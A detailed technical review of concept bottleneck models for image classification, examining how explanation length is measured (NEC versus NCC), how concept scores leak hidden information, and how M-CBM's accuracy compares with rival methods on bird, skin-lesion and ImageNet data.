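That may be too few concepts if pictures within a class vary a lot. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in a field. Recognising the two kinds of picture takes different concepts. Each explanation could still be short, because a peeled pineapple doesn't need the concepts for a field, but both sets count towards the class's NEC.

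The limit most restricts models whose final layer connects every concept to every class. At an NEC of 5, these models have only five concepts to share among all the classes. Srivastava and colleagues tested one such method, LM4CV, at this limit on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its accuracy was 3.77%. They conclude that fully connected final layers are inefficient to interpret. That seems fair, although the result is a poor measure of how well LM4CV works in normal use.

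### The number of contributing concepts

De Santis and colleagues' alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), counts the concepts that matter for each picture. For picture i and class r, the absolute contribution of concept k is its contribution without the sign:

u_k = |score_k × weight_k,r|

Ignoring the sign means that evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. The next step is to sort the contributions from largest to smallest, written u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on, and add them up until they reach a set share τ of the total:

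NCC_τ = (1/(|D|·C)) Σᵢ Σᵣ min{κ : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ(u₁ + … + u_K)}

Here K is the number of concepts, D is the set of pictures and κ is the number of concepts needed for one picture and one class. NCC is the average of κ over all pictures and all classes. The researchers set τ to 0.95.

M-CBM's explanation for an ImageNet picture of a bridegroom shows how the count works:

| Concept | Contribution | Running total | Share of total |
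|---|---|---|---|
| bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | 4.07 | 4.07 | 41.8% |
| group of people in celebratory or formal attire | 2.06 | 6.13 | 62.9% |
| men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie | 1.62 | 7.75 | 79.6% |
| wedding dress bodice and upper skirt | 1.27 | 9.02 | 92.6% |
| standing person in formal or distinctive clothing | 0.46 | 9.48 | 97.3% |
| 2,643 other concepts combined | 0.26 | 9.74 | 100% |

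Four concepts fall short of 95% and five exceed it, so the count is five. At 90% coverage it would be four.

The 0.26 in the last row is a net sum in which positive and negative contributions cancel, but this calculation treats it as an absolute total. If the other concepts added 0.40 and subtracted 0.14, their absolute total would be 0.54. The top five would then cover only 94.6%, and the count would be at least six. Five is correct only if the absolute total of the remaining concepts is no more than about 0.50. Most of the 2,643 probably contribute nothing, because their weight for this class is zero.

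The same calculation gives four concepts for the shrike and four for the melanoma, whose remainders both round to zero.

An explanation can use few concepts and still be poor. For the bridegroom picture, the label-free model needed only three: "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom". "Groom" nearly restates the answer, and the model's confidence was just 13.5%.

### How the two measures compare

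At 100% coverage, NCC equals NEC. Every concept with a non-zero contribution must be counted. A contribution is zero only if the weight or the score is zero, and a standardised score is almost never exactly zero. The count for a class is therefore its number of non-zero weights for every picture, and the average over classes is NEC.

At 95% coverage the smallest contributions drop out, so a model's NCC can't be higher than its NEC and is usually lower. A limit of five is therefore looser under NCC, and a fair comparison can't set one method's accuracy at NCC = 5 against another's at NEC = 5. De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM under both limits:

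| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Concepts available | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Concepts kept at NCC = 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
| Concepts kept at NEC = 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | 72.54% | 69.38% | 71.23% |
| Average accuracy, NEC 5 to 30 | 73.70% | 73.47% | 73.00% |

The choice of measure matters most for skin lesions, where seven classes allow at most 35 concepts at NEC = 5. The model kept 29 concepts at that limit and 47 at NCC = 5. Those 47 concepts need at least 47 non-zero weights, so the NCC = 5 model has an NEC of at least 6.7. That model was also 3.4 percentage points more accurate, which is about 50 more correct answers on a test set of roughly 1,500 pictures. On birds and ImageNet, where NEC = 5 allows far more concepts, the difference was about one point.

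These results support the argument that NEC penalises tasks with few classes. Many medical tasks have few classes, so NCC would be useful for them. But the evidence comes from one method and one collection with few classes.

### The "five concepts" in the announcement

The model uses an average of five concepts per prediction, and a given picture may need more or fewer, although MIT News described the model as restricted to "only five concepts for each prediction". Across its pictures, the skin-lesion model uses 47 concepts, and the ImageNet model uses 2,572.

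The average also covers the classes the model rejects, so each bird photograph contributes one count for the predicted species and 199 for the others. De Santis and colleagues note that NCC can instead be calculated for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a user sees. The average for predicted classes could be higher or lower than five.

Concepts outside the 95% still affect the result. In the bridegroom example, the other 2,643 concepts contribute a net 0.26. Removing that contribution would lower the model's confidence from 75% to about 70%, if the totals for other classes stayed the same. That wouldn't change this answer, but it could change one where two classes were nearly tied.

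### What later papers have used

At least two papers published after M-CBM still use NEC. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, from May 2026, reports accuracy at five NEC levels between 5 and 100. The method's concept scores are often exactly zero, so a concept can have a weight for a class but contribute nothing to the prediction for a particular picture. NEC therefore overstates the length of many explanations, and NCC would suit the method better.

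*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, from June 2026, also reports accuracy at NEC = 5. Two of its four researchers had helped to introduce the measure. But their model applies the limit separately to each picture and class, adding up only the five largest concept contributions. Different pictures can therefore use different concepts, which avoids the problem with NEC that led De Santis and colleagues to propose NCC. This approach is also much closer to what MIT News described, since no class score can depend on more than five concepts.

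The researchers tested how much of the model's accuracy depends on its strongest concepts. On ImageNet, accuracy was 47.4% with only the top concept, 70.7% with two and 79.2% with three, compared with 81.7% for the full model. With three randomly chosen concepts that supported the prediction, it was 54.9%. Removing the top three reduced accuracy to 12.9%, while removing three random ones reduced it to 47.8%. Evidently, a handful of concepts can support accurate predictions on a large task, at least in a model trained under that limit. M-CBM would need its own test because its final layer uses every concept with a non-zero weight.

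### How many concepts people can use

One explanation in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) accounts for the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts, from "bed" at +4.2 down to "flower" at −0.1. The paper also reports a study in which 125 online workers had to identify which concepts were present in a picture. They recognised 71.7% when the explanation had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, which the researchers recommend as an upper limit.

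*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses that study as its benchmark for explanation length. It reports that the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and that accuracy was highest with eight or fewer.

An average of five is well below these limits, but the study doesn't show that five concepts are better than eight, or that short explanations help people much. Participants correctly predicted the model's output 64.8% of the time when they saw eight concepts, compared with 60.0% when they saw example pictures instead. Results varied so widely between participants that Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded concept explanations had little or no advantage.

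M-CBM's concepts may also be harder to check than those in the study, which were mostly simple objects such as beds and lamps. Some of M-CBM's concept names combine several properties, as the top one for the melanoma picture does. NEC and NCC both count such a name as one concept, but a doctor would have to check each property. A naming model that put more properties into each name could make explanations harder to use without raising either count.

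## How concept scores leak hidden information

NCC counts the concepts behind a prediction, but it can't establish that each score measures the concept it is named after. Because of information leakage, small differences between scores can carry information beyond the named concept.

Suppose four invented species differ in wing and leg colour, and a model has only one concept, "black wings":

| Species | Wings | Legs | "Black wings" score |
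|---|---|---|---|
| A | black | red | 3 |
| B | black | yellow | 2 |
| C | white | red | −2 |
| D | white | yellow | −3 |

Every score has the right sign, so the detector is perfect by the usual test. But red-legged birds score one point higher than yellow-legged birds with the same wings, and the final layer can use that difference. Suppose species A has a weight of 3 and an offset of −4.5, and species B has a weight of 2 and an offset of −2. A score of 3 gives totals of 4.5 for A and 4.0 for B, so the model predicts A. A score of 2 gives 1.5 and 2.0, so it predicts B. The model tells the two species apart by their legs, but its explanation for both is "black wings", and a birdwatcher who checked that explanation would find nothing to correct.

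M-CBM's detectors train only on concept labels, so training doesn't reward them for encoding the species. Their scores can still leak information about the species, because the backbone learned its features to separate species, and most weighted sums of those features will differ somewhat from one species to the next.

Leakage sometimes shows up in a model's output. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores for "athletic performance" in a model that sorts news articles. Early in training, articles about food, music and technology formed separate clusters, although these subjects have little to do with athletics. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows a standard bottleneck model's explanation for a picture of a cat, which includes "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

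### Why the names can stop mattering

With enough concept scores, the final layer can undo the bottleneck. Take a backbone with two features, a₁ and a₂, whose original classifier computes a₁ − 3a₂ for some class. Two meaningless concepts have the scores s₁ = a₁ + a₂ and s₂ = a₁ − a₂. If the final layer gives them weights of −1 and 2, the class total is

−s₁ + 2s₂ = a₁ − 3a₂

This is exactly the original total, whatever the two concepts are called. In larger networks too, if there are at least as many concepts as features and the scores don't duplicate one another, the final layer can recover every feature and reproduce any linear classifier built on them.

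Fewer concepts recover the features only in part, but that may be enough. Citing earlier studies, De Santis and colleagues give a rule of thumb that even random words can preserve the black-box model's accuracy once there are about half as many concepts as features. They also cite a test by Srivastava and colleagues in which a dense final layer on top of an untrained concept layer recovered the original accuracy as the number of concepts approached the number of features. The effect weakened as the final layer became sparser.

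The table shows the results of applying the rule to M-CBM and two competitors. VLG-CBM-CA (CA stands for "class-agnostic") is the modified version of VLG-CBM that searches every picture for every concept.

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| M-CBM concepts | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| **M-CBM concepts as a share of features** | **54%** | **3.6%** | **129%** |
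| Label-free concepts as a share of features | 41% | 1.7% | 221% |
| VLG-CBM-CA concepts as a share of features | 104% | 3.9% | not run |

By this rule, M-CBM is slightly above the threshold for birds, far above it for ImageNet and far below it for skin lesions. But the rule assumes a dense final layer, and M-CBM's is sparse, so the bird and ImageNet figures probably overstate the risk of leakage.

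The skin-lesion figure may understate the leakage, because the rule doesn't account for the number of classes. Choosing among seven diagnoses depends only on six differences between class totals, so the final layer doesn't need to recover all 2,048 features. Wang and Paschke tested random phrases on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using 512 features from CLIP. A standard bottleneck model with only 64 phrases, one-eighth the number of features, was 90% accurate, compared with about 95% for a classifier trained directly on the features.

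De Santis and colleagues also suspect that tasks with fewer classes leak more. When they used InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1 to name and label concepts, accuracy fell much less on birds and skin lesions than on ImageNet. On birds, the detectors' chance of ranking a picture with a concept above one without it dropped from 90% to 74%, judged by each language model's own labels. Yet average accuracy across six sparsity levels fell only from 74.2% to 74.0%. Noisier labels could explain part of the drop in ranking. Still, if the final layer relied only on the named concepts, accuracy should have fallen more with much worse detectors.

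### The random-word test

If a model is as accurate with meaningless concept names as with the real ones, its accuracy is no evidence that the names matter. De Santis and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs. They kept the number of concepts the same but replaced each one with "bird" followed by a random English word of three to eight letters, such as "bird pizza". Including "bird" kept the phrases relevant enough that the labelling models would mark them as present in some photographs.

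At an NCC of about 1.5, the original VLG-CBM came close to the black-box network's 76.67% accuracy, whether its concepts were real or random. The cause is how it labels photographs. If the system assigns "bird pizza" to the great grey shrike, the object detector looks for it only in photographs of shrikes and marks it in some of them. The system labels every other photograph as lacking the concept without checking. The easiest way to match these labels is to recognise shrikes, so the concept becomes a stand-in for the species. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because one such concept is enough to identify a species.

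VLG-CBM-CA removes that shortcut. It was much less accurate than the original with both real and random names, and its accuracy rose as it used more concepts, as one would expect of a working bottleneck. Real concepts gave slightly higher accuracy than random words at low NCC.

For M-CBM, the researchers followed the usual procedure but left out the reference grids, which would have shown GPT-4.1 the original concept. With random words, M-CBM and VLG-CBM-CA performed about equally well. M-CBM with its real concepts was more accurate than both at an NCC of 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards it did no better than with random words.

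Accuracy at an NCC of 10 or more is therefore weak evidence that M-CBM relies on the meaning of its concepts. The model with real names may still use them as intended, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The average over six levels from 5 to 30 is little better, because random words do as well as real names at five of those levels, so accuracy at an NCC of 5 is stronger evidence.

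Even at low NCC, random words gave far better accuracy than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The researchers acknowledge that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage. But random words may still carry some meaning for a language model. GPT-4.1 might mark reddish birds for "bird rust", for example, and a detector trained on those labels would learn something real about colour. The test would then overstate leakage. It could also overstate the value of real names, because only the real concepts had reference grids.

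De Santis and colleagues ran the test only on birds. It would be more informative on ImageNet, where M-CBM has more concepts than features, and on skin lesions, where there are few classes to separate.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers can measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) measures the uncertainty about the class y, and the mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing a concept's true value c reduces that uncertainty on average. To compare c with the model's score ĉ, Moreau and colleagues use two measures proposed by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues.

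Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a score carries about the class:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

If the four invented species are equally common, H(y) is 2 bits. True wing colour halves the possibilities and so provides 1 bit, but the "black wings" score identifies the species and so provides 2 bits. CTL is therefore (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. The example can also include a second concept, "red legs", with a perfect yes-or-no score. True wing colour and leg colour share no information, but the two scores share 1 bit because the wing score also encodes leg colour. The scores have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

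Both formulas require the true concept values, which don't exist for M-CBM. GPT-4.1's labels could be used instead, but wherever GPT-4.1 was wrong, a detector that responded to the real concept could appear to leak. The formulas also count real differences of degree as leakage. If one species has blacker wings than another, a score that reflects this carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Because the formulas measure scores only singly or in pairs, they can also miss information spread across many scores. A final layer can combine that information to reconstruct the backbone's features.

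In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of missing labels by generating their own benchmark pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. A known formula links a robot's body parts to its type. They trained four kinds of model on 12 concepts that annotators might list. These concepts covered six of the ten foot shapes in the test pictures.

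| Model | How it handles concepts | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | one score per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | a learned list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | a probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | joint training of concept detection and prediction | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ProbCBM leaks the most on both measures, and CEM leaks about twice as much as the basic CBM. ProbCBM and CEM have more room in each concept for extra information. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences between models mean little.

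ECBM's near-zero leakage values are misleading. Until a user corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the robot's type from the image rather than from its concept scores, so it doesn't rely on hidden information in those scores. A model can therefore have low leakage even if its concepts explain nothing about its prediction.

The same paper has a test that needs no true labels. The researchers replaced a model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers. For example, a score that favoured "present" became a standard value for "present", which removed the fine detail without changing the answer. They then compared the effect with supplying the correct answers. The table gives the change in accuracy for label-free models, averaged over the robots whose scores they replaced.

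| Source of the concepts | Model's own answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| listed as if by annotators, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| single words chosen by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

These models did worse when given correct answers, mostly or entirely because this discarded the fine detail in their concept scores. The basic CBM, whose final layer had learned from true yes-or-no values, did no worse when given its own answers.

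Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar contrast in photographs of 25 bird species, also in a single run. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered that of a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%. On a skin lesion dataset, correcting all seven of the clinicians' concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and ended at 68.8% after all of them.

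M-CBM also trains its final layer on continuous scores and derives its concepts automatically. De Santis and colleagues could run the own-answers test on it without new labels.

### The dispute over leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that these models lack a true bottleneck. Training rewards each score for predicting its concept but usually doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

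They argue that this undermines corrections as well as explanations. To mark a concept as present, a user has to give it a score. But if the score also depends on other properties of the picture, the concept's presence doesn't determine the right score. In the four-species example, a user looking at species B might confirm its black wings by raising the score from 2 to 3. The user is right about the wings, but the answer changes from B to A.

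Almudévar and colleagues support this with a formal analysis and report that models with an explicit limit on extra information are easier to interpret and correct. Moreau and colleagues also compared four models on news articles with pictures. Only their own low-leakage model kept gaining accuracy as they corrected more concepts, while a model with much more leakage became less accurate.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A list is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the picture X contains information about the class Y that the listed concepts C don't provide. A model without leakage can't use that information, so it loses accuracy.

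The paper's main example uses only 22 bird concepts. A model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A leaky model, with 500 unnamed units added to the 22 concepts, was 73.3% accurate and detected the concepts almost as well. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts as in the leak-free model. That is about the same overlap as between two leak-free models trained from different random seeds (4.45).

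These results depend on how the leaky model was trained. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions:

- The leftover information R, which lies outside the concept parts of the representation, makes up for what the list lacks: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- Whatever a concept contributes to the prediction stays in the part that a user changes when correcting it.

Training adds a penalty for predictions that are wrong after every concept has been set to its true value. Without the penalty, the leaky model shared on average only 2.01 of its top five weights with the leak-free one. Correcting the concept scores also did almost nothing for several leaky models until the penalty was added. With the penalty, corrections helped even an ordinary network with no concept training.

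Espinosa Zarlenga makes a convincing case that leakage doesn't always prevent corrections from working, but a weaker case that it leaves explanations intact. The five largest weights can match even if the 500 unnamed units together supply much of the evidence, as the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests they do. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model would be less accurate and could explain no more. This is reasonable if the user knows how much is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit spurious cues, but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks. Exposing such cues is one of the main reasons a doctor would want an explanation.

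M-CBM has no separate units for information outside its named concepts. Any such information that leaks through is mixed into a concept's score, so it appears in the explanation as part of that concept, and correcting the score overwrites it. Espinosa Zarlenga's model has extra units, which at least make it possible to report how much of a prediction comes from outside the named concepts.

The penalty also worked on a model that, like M-CBM, has one number per concept, but it requires the true value of every concept in each training picture. GPT-4.1 labelled at most about 24 of the 278 concepts in the average bird photograph. Verghese and colleagues found that even models trained to do well after a full set of corrections can get slightly worse after a partial one.

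### Ways to reduce leakage

M-CBM relies on sparsity to limit leakage. With few concepts per class, the final layer can't combine hundreds of scores to rebuild the backbone's features. But each score the model uses can still carry hidden information, and sparsity did nothing to stop the leakage from VLG-CBM's class-based labels.

Another option is to round every score to yes or no before the final layer. Almudévar and colleagues describe these "hard" models as an ad hoc form of information bottleneck. Rounding the "black wings" scores would give species A and B the same value, so the scores would no longer leak leg colour, but the model couldn't tell the two species apart. Rounding also can't stop many concepts from leaking information together. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 species, and M-CBM has 278 bird concepts.

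Almudévar and colleagues' method, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model (unrelated to M-CBM despite the similar abbreviation), instead changes the training by adding a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ carries about the picture beyond the true concept Cⱼ. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty becomes a squared error that pulls the score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Species B's score of 2 would move towards 3, and the difference that encoded leg colour would shrink. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences less useful. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies the same principle.

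Moreau and colleagues penalise concept-task leakage (CTL) directly. They also replace the final layer's fixed weights with learned curves, one for each concept and class, so that the model can predict well with less extra information in the scores. On news articles, adding the leakage penalty lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. On 15 bird species, a harder task, their full method was 79.3% accurate with a CTL of 0.026, compared with 69.8% and 0.063 for a label-free model. An ordinary network without a bottleneck was still much more accurate, at 91.3%. With a larger version of CLIP, a model whose final layer learned from the concept labels leaked less than theirs but was less accurate. Their concept labels came from automatic similarity scores, so any errors in those scores also affect the leakage figures.

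Either penalty would be hard to add to M-CBM. Its backbone is frozen and each detector is a single set of weights, so a detector has little capacity to discard unwanted information. Retraining the backbone would increase that capacity, but it would also change the original classifier's features, and the point of the method is to draw concepts from those features.

De Santis and colleagues suggest adding more bottleneck layers so that less information gets through, but they haven't tested this. Wang and Paschke studied a related design that arranges the bottlenecks in a tree. The tree groups classes by the similarity of their CLIP features, and each branching point has its own small set of concepts. For CIFAR-10, the first branch separates animals from vehicles, and a later one separates domesticated animals from the rest. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along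 its path, with a learned adjustment. Concepts such as "side doors" belong to the vehicle branch, so they aren't used to separate cats from dogs.

They show that a standard bottleneck needs a number of random concepts roughly proportional to the number of features to keep the classes separable. A tree needs that many at every branching point. They tested trees with four branching points against standard models with the same total number of concepts:

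| | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, random phrases | 89.2% | 52.2% |
| Tree, random phrases | 76.5% | 47.1% |
| Standard model (LaBo), real concepts | 90.9% | 65.1% |
| Tree, real concepts | 91.6% | 65.7% |
| Effective concepts per class (NEC), LaBo | 57.7 | 357.9 |
| Effective concepts per class (NEC), tree | 6.9 | 109.3 |

Real concepts improved the standard model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points and the tree's by 15, so the tree's accuracy depends much more on the meaning of its concepts. The benefit is smaller on birds, where random phrases still gave the tree more than two-thirds of the accuracy it had with real concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point in the CIFAR-10 tree as many random phrases as the standard model had in total, the two were about equally accurate.

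It isn't clear that a tree would help M-CBM. The standard models in the table had no sparsity penalty, whereas M-CBM can work with about five concepts per class, far fewer than the bird tree's 109. Every branching point in a tree also receives the image features directly, while each layer in the stack that De Santis and colleagues have in mind would receive only the previous layer's output. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so an extra linear layer would block leakage only if a step between them, such as rounding or reducing the number of concepts, discarded information.

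## How accurate the method is, and against what

On the bird photographs, M-CBM was no more accurate with real concepts than with random words once it could use ten or more per prediction. Its accuracy at an NCC of 5 is therefore the best evidence that the concepts are useful. De Santis and colleagues compared it at this NCC with the original black-box networks and three earlier methods. DN-CBM appears twice in the table because it ran on two versions of CLIP, one a ResNet and the other a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate.

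| Accuracy at NCC = 5 | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Skin lesions, balanced | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 76.67% | 79.37% | 75.37% | 76.15% |
| **M-CBM** | **73.70%** | **72.75%** | **70.14%** | **72.18%** |
| VLG-CBM-CA | 69.12% | 64.55% | 64.63% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 64.29% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM (CLIP ViT) | 48.12% | 43.92% | 42.47% | 60.23% |
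| DN-CBM (CLIP ResNet) | 38.21% | 35.38% | 39.85% | 46.71% |
| M-CBM's gap to the black box, in points | 2.97 | 6.62 | 5.23 | 3.97 |

The balanced column averages the accuracy for each of the seven diagnoses, so a model that gave every lesion the same diagnosis would score about 14%.

M-CBM is the most accurate concept bottleneck in every column, by at least 4.5 points. It is less accurate than the black-box models, and the gap is largest, at 6.6 points, on skin lesions, the only medical task. On a test set of roughly 1,500 lesions, that means about 100 extra mistakes, or a third more than the black-box model makes.

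### What happens with longer explanations

The researchers also averaged each method's accuracy over six NCC levels, from 5 to 30:

| Average accuracy, NCC 5 to 30 | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Skin lesions, balanced | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-CBM** | **74.18%** | **75.51%** | **71.54%** | **73.64%** |
| VLG-CBM-CA | 72.25% | 72.61% | 70.80% | not run |
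| Label-free CBM | 71.09% | 67.55% | 67.30% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM (CLIP ViT) | 66.19% | 56.08% | 53.56% | 69.98% |
| DN-CBM (CLIP ResNet) | 48.98% | 54.61% | 52.85% | 57.24% |
| M-CBM's gap to the black box, in points | 2.49 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 2.51 |

M-CBM still has the highest average in every column, but these averages include level 5, where its lead is largest. Over the other five levels, M-CBM averages 74.3% on birds and the Label-free model averages 73.7%. On skin lesions, VLG-CBM-CA's average balanced accuracy is slightly higher than M-CBM's, at 72.0% against 71.8%. M-CBM keeps a lead of about two points on ImageNet, where it averages 73.9% and the better version of DN-CBM averages 71.9%.

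M-CBM's main advantage is therefore that it needs few concepts, which matters if people are going to read the explanations. But a user who would accept 10 or 20 concepts per prediction has much less reason, on accuracy alone, to prefer M-CBM to the older methods.

### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

The comparison with Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM-CA is the fairest, because both used the same backbones as M-CBM. DN-CBM works only with CLIP, which was trained on general pictures and captions, whereas M-CBM's bird backbone had already been trained to tell these 200 species apart. De Santis and colleagues don't report how accurate an ordinary classifier would be on CLIP's features, so it's unclear how much of DN-CBM's low accuracy comes from its backbone and how much from its concepts.

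Stammer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each method with a black-box classifier built on the same backbone. On skin lesions, DN-CBM came closer to its black-box classifier than their new method, AnyBottle, did, though it used about ten times as many concepts. Two of the AnyBottle researchers had also helped create DN-CBM. A limit of five concepts seems to reduce DN-CBM's accuracy much more than higher limits do. In De Santis and colleagues' bird test, the ViT version was 48.1% accurate at an NCC of 5 but averaged 69.8% across the levels from 10 to 30.

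The ImageNet comparison leaves out VLG-CBM-CA, the strongest competing method on birds and skin lesions, because labelling the pictures for it would have taken about 300 GPU-days. The researchers could have reduced that time by labelling only a sample of pictures per concept, as M-CBM does. With VLG-CBM-CA left out, M-CBM's ten-point lead on ImageNet is over Label-free CBM, which was well behind VLG-CBM-CA on birds.

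The methods also differ in which model labels the pictures. M-CBM learned from GPT-4.1's labels, VLG-CBM-CA from an object detector's, and Label-free CBM from CLIP's scores. A better labelling model could account for part of M-CBM's lead, even if concepts from the backbone were no better than ones listed in advance.

The researchers could test this by having GPT-4.1 label the concepts on VLG-CBM-CA's lists. At M-CBM's price of $0.14 per concept, this would cost about $75 for the 535 bird concepts and $11 for the 80 skin lesion concepts. The researchers would need another way to choose the pictures, since a concept from a written list has no autoencoder unit, but the experiment would still be cheap.

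The published error bars are little help in judging the comparison. At an NCC of 5, they range from ±0.09 to ±0.21 points for M-CBM, and the rivals have none. The error bars cover only the variation among three training runs with the same concepts and labels, not the chance variation from which pictures are in the test set. With test sets of this size, that chance variation alone could shift an accuracy by about one point on birds and two on skin lesions. M-CBM's leads at an NCC of 5 are too large to be explained by it, but its 0.7-point lead in average balanced accuracy could be.

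### How well the detectors predict their concepts

De Santis and colleagues tested the concept detectors using ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen picture with the concept higher than a randomly chosen picture without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Suppose two birds with hooked bills get scores of 2.1 and 0.4, and three birds without them get 1.0, −0.5 and −2.0. There are six ways to pair a bird with a hooked bill and a bird without one. The bird with the hooked bill has the higher score in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 83%. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector whose probabilities are all too high can still do well.

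| ROC-AUC on test pictures | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM, average concept | 90.04% | 80.57% | 88.90% |
| VLG-CBM-CA, average concept | 62.03% | 73.37% | not run |
| M-CBM, worst tenth of concepts | 79.05% | 66.98% | 78.36% |
| VLG-CBM-CA, worst tenth of concepts | 45.60% | 52.92% | not run |

VLG-CBM-CA's worst bird detectors rank pictures slightly worse than random guessing. M-CBM's worst detectors are better than VLG-CBM-CA's average detector on birds, but not on skin lesions.

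Each method was scored on predicting its own concepts, as labelled by its own labelling model, so these scores don't compare the two methods on the same test. A high score shows only that the labels are consistent enough to learn. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that a detector learned its concept as intended. They also note that the object detector may label less accurately than GPT-4.1, especially on medical images, but they had no correct labels to check this against.

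M-CBM's test may also have been easier because it selects pictures by the autoencoder unit's activity, which leaves out many borderline cases on ImageNet. The unit and the new detector both use the same backbone features, so pictures that produce sharply different activity in the unit will often produce sharply different outputs from the detector. The negatives include look-alike pictures, which make the task harder, but VLG-CBM-CA's labels cover every picture, including all the borderline ones.

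### The rerun with an open-weight model

De Santis and colleagues repeated the process with InternVL3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, instead of GPT-4.1. They also replaced OpenAI's text-embedding model, which finds duplicate concept names, with an open one, but kept the same backbones.

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Skin lesions, balanced | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
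|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, NCC = 5 | 73.70% | 72.75% | 70.14% | 72.18% |
| **InternVL3.5, NCC = 5** | **71.40%** | **67.33%** | **69.26%** | **56.76%** |
| Best rival, NCC = 5 | 69.12% | 64.55% | 64.63% | 62.20% |
| GPT-4.1, average | 74.18% | 75.51% | 71.54% | 73.64% |
| InternVL3.5, average | 74.02% | 74.25% | 72.20% | 68.76% |
| Concepts, GPT-4.1 | 278 | 73 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Concepts, InternVL3.5 | 195 | 38 | 38 | 1,768 |

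On ImageNet, M-CBM loses 15 points at an NCC of 5 and falls behind both Label-free CBM and the ViT version of DN-CBM. It stays ahead of every competing method on birds and skin lesions, but its lead in ordinary accuracy shrinks from 4.6 to 2.3 points on birds and from 8.2 to 2.8 on skin lesions. To be accurate, the method evidently needs a good model to name and label the concepts it takes from the backbone.

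The researchers think InternVL3.5's generic concept names and poorer labels lower accuracy most on ImageNet because its 1,000 classes need more concepts and better labels. They suspect leakage is worse on birds and skin lesions, where it would hide some of the lost accuracy.

The number of concepts can't be the whole explanation. The skin lesion dataset lost 48% of its concepts and ImageNet only 33%, yet accuracy fell three times as far on ImageNet. Leakage fits some of the other results better. On skin lesions, average balanced accuracy rose slightly with InternVL3.5, although the detectors became worse at predicting their concepts. On ImageNet, most of the accuracy loss disappears as explanations get longer. Over the levels from 10 to 30, the InternVL3.5 version averages 71.2%, less than three points below the GPT-4.1 version.

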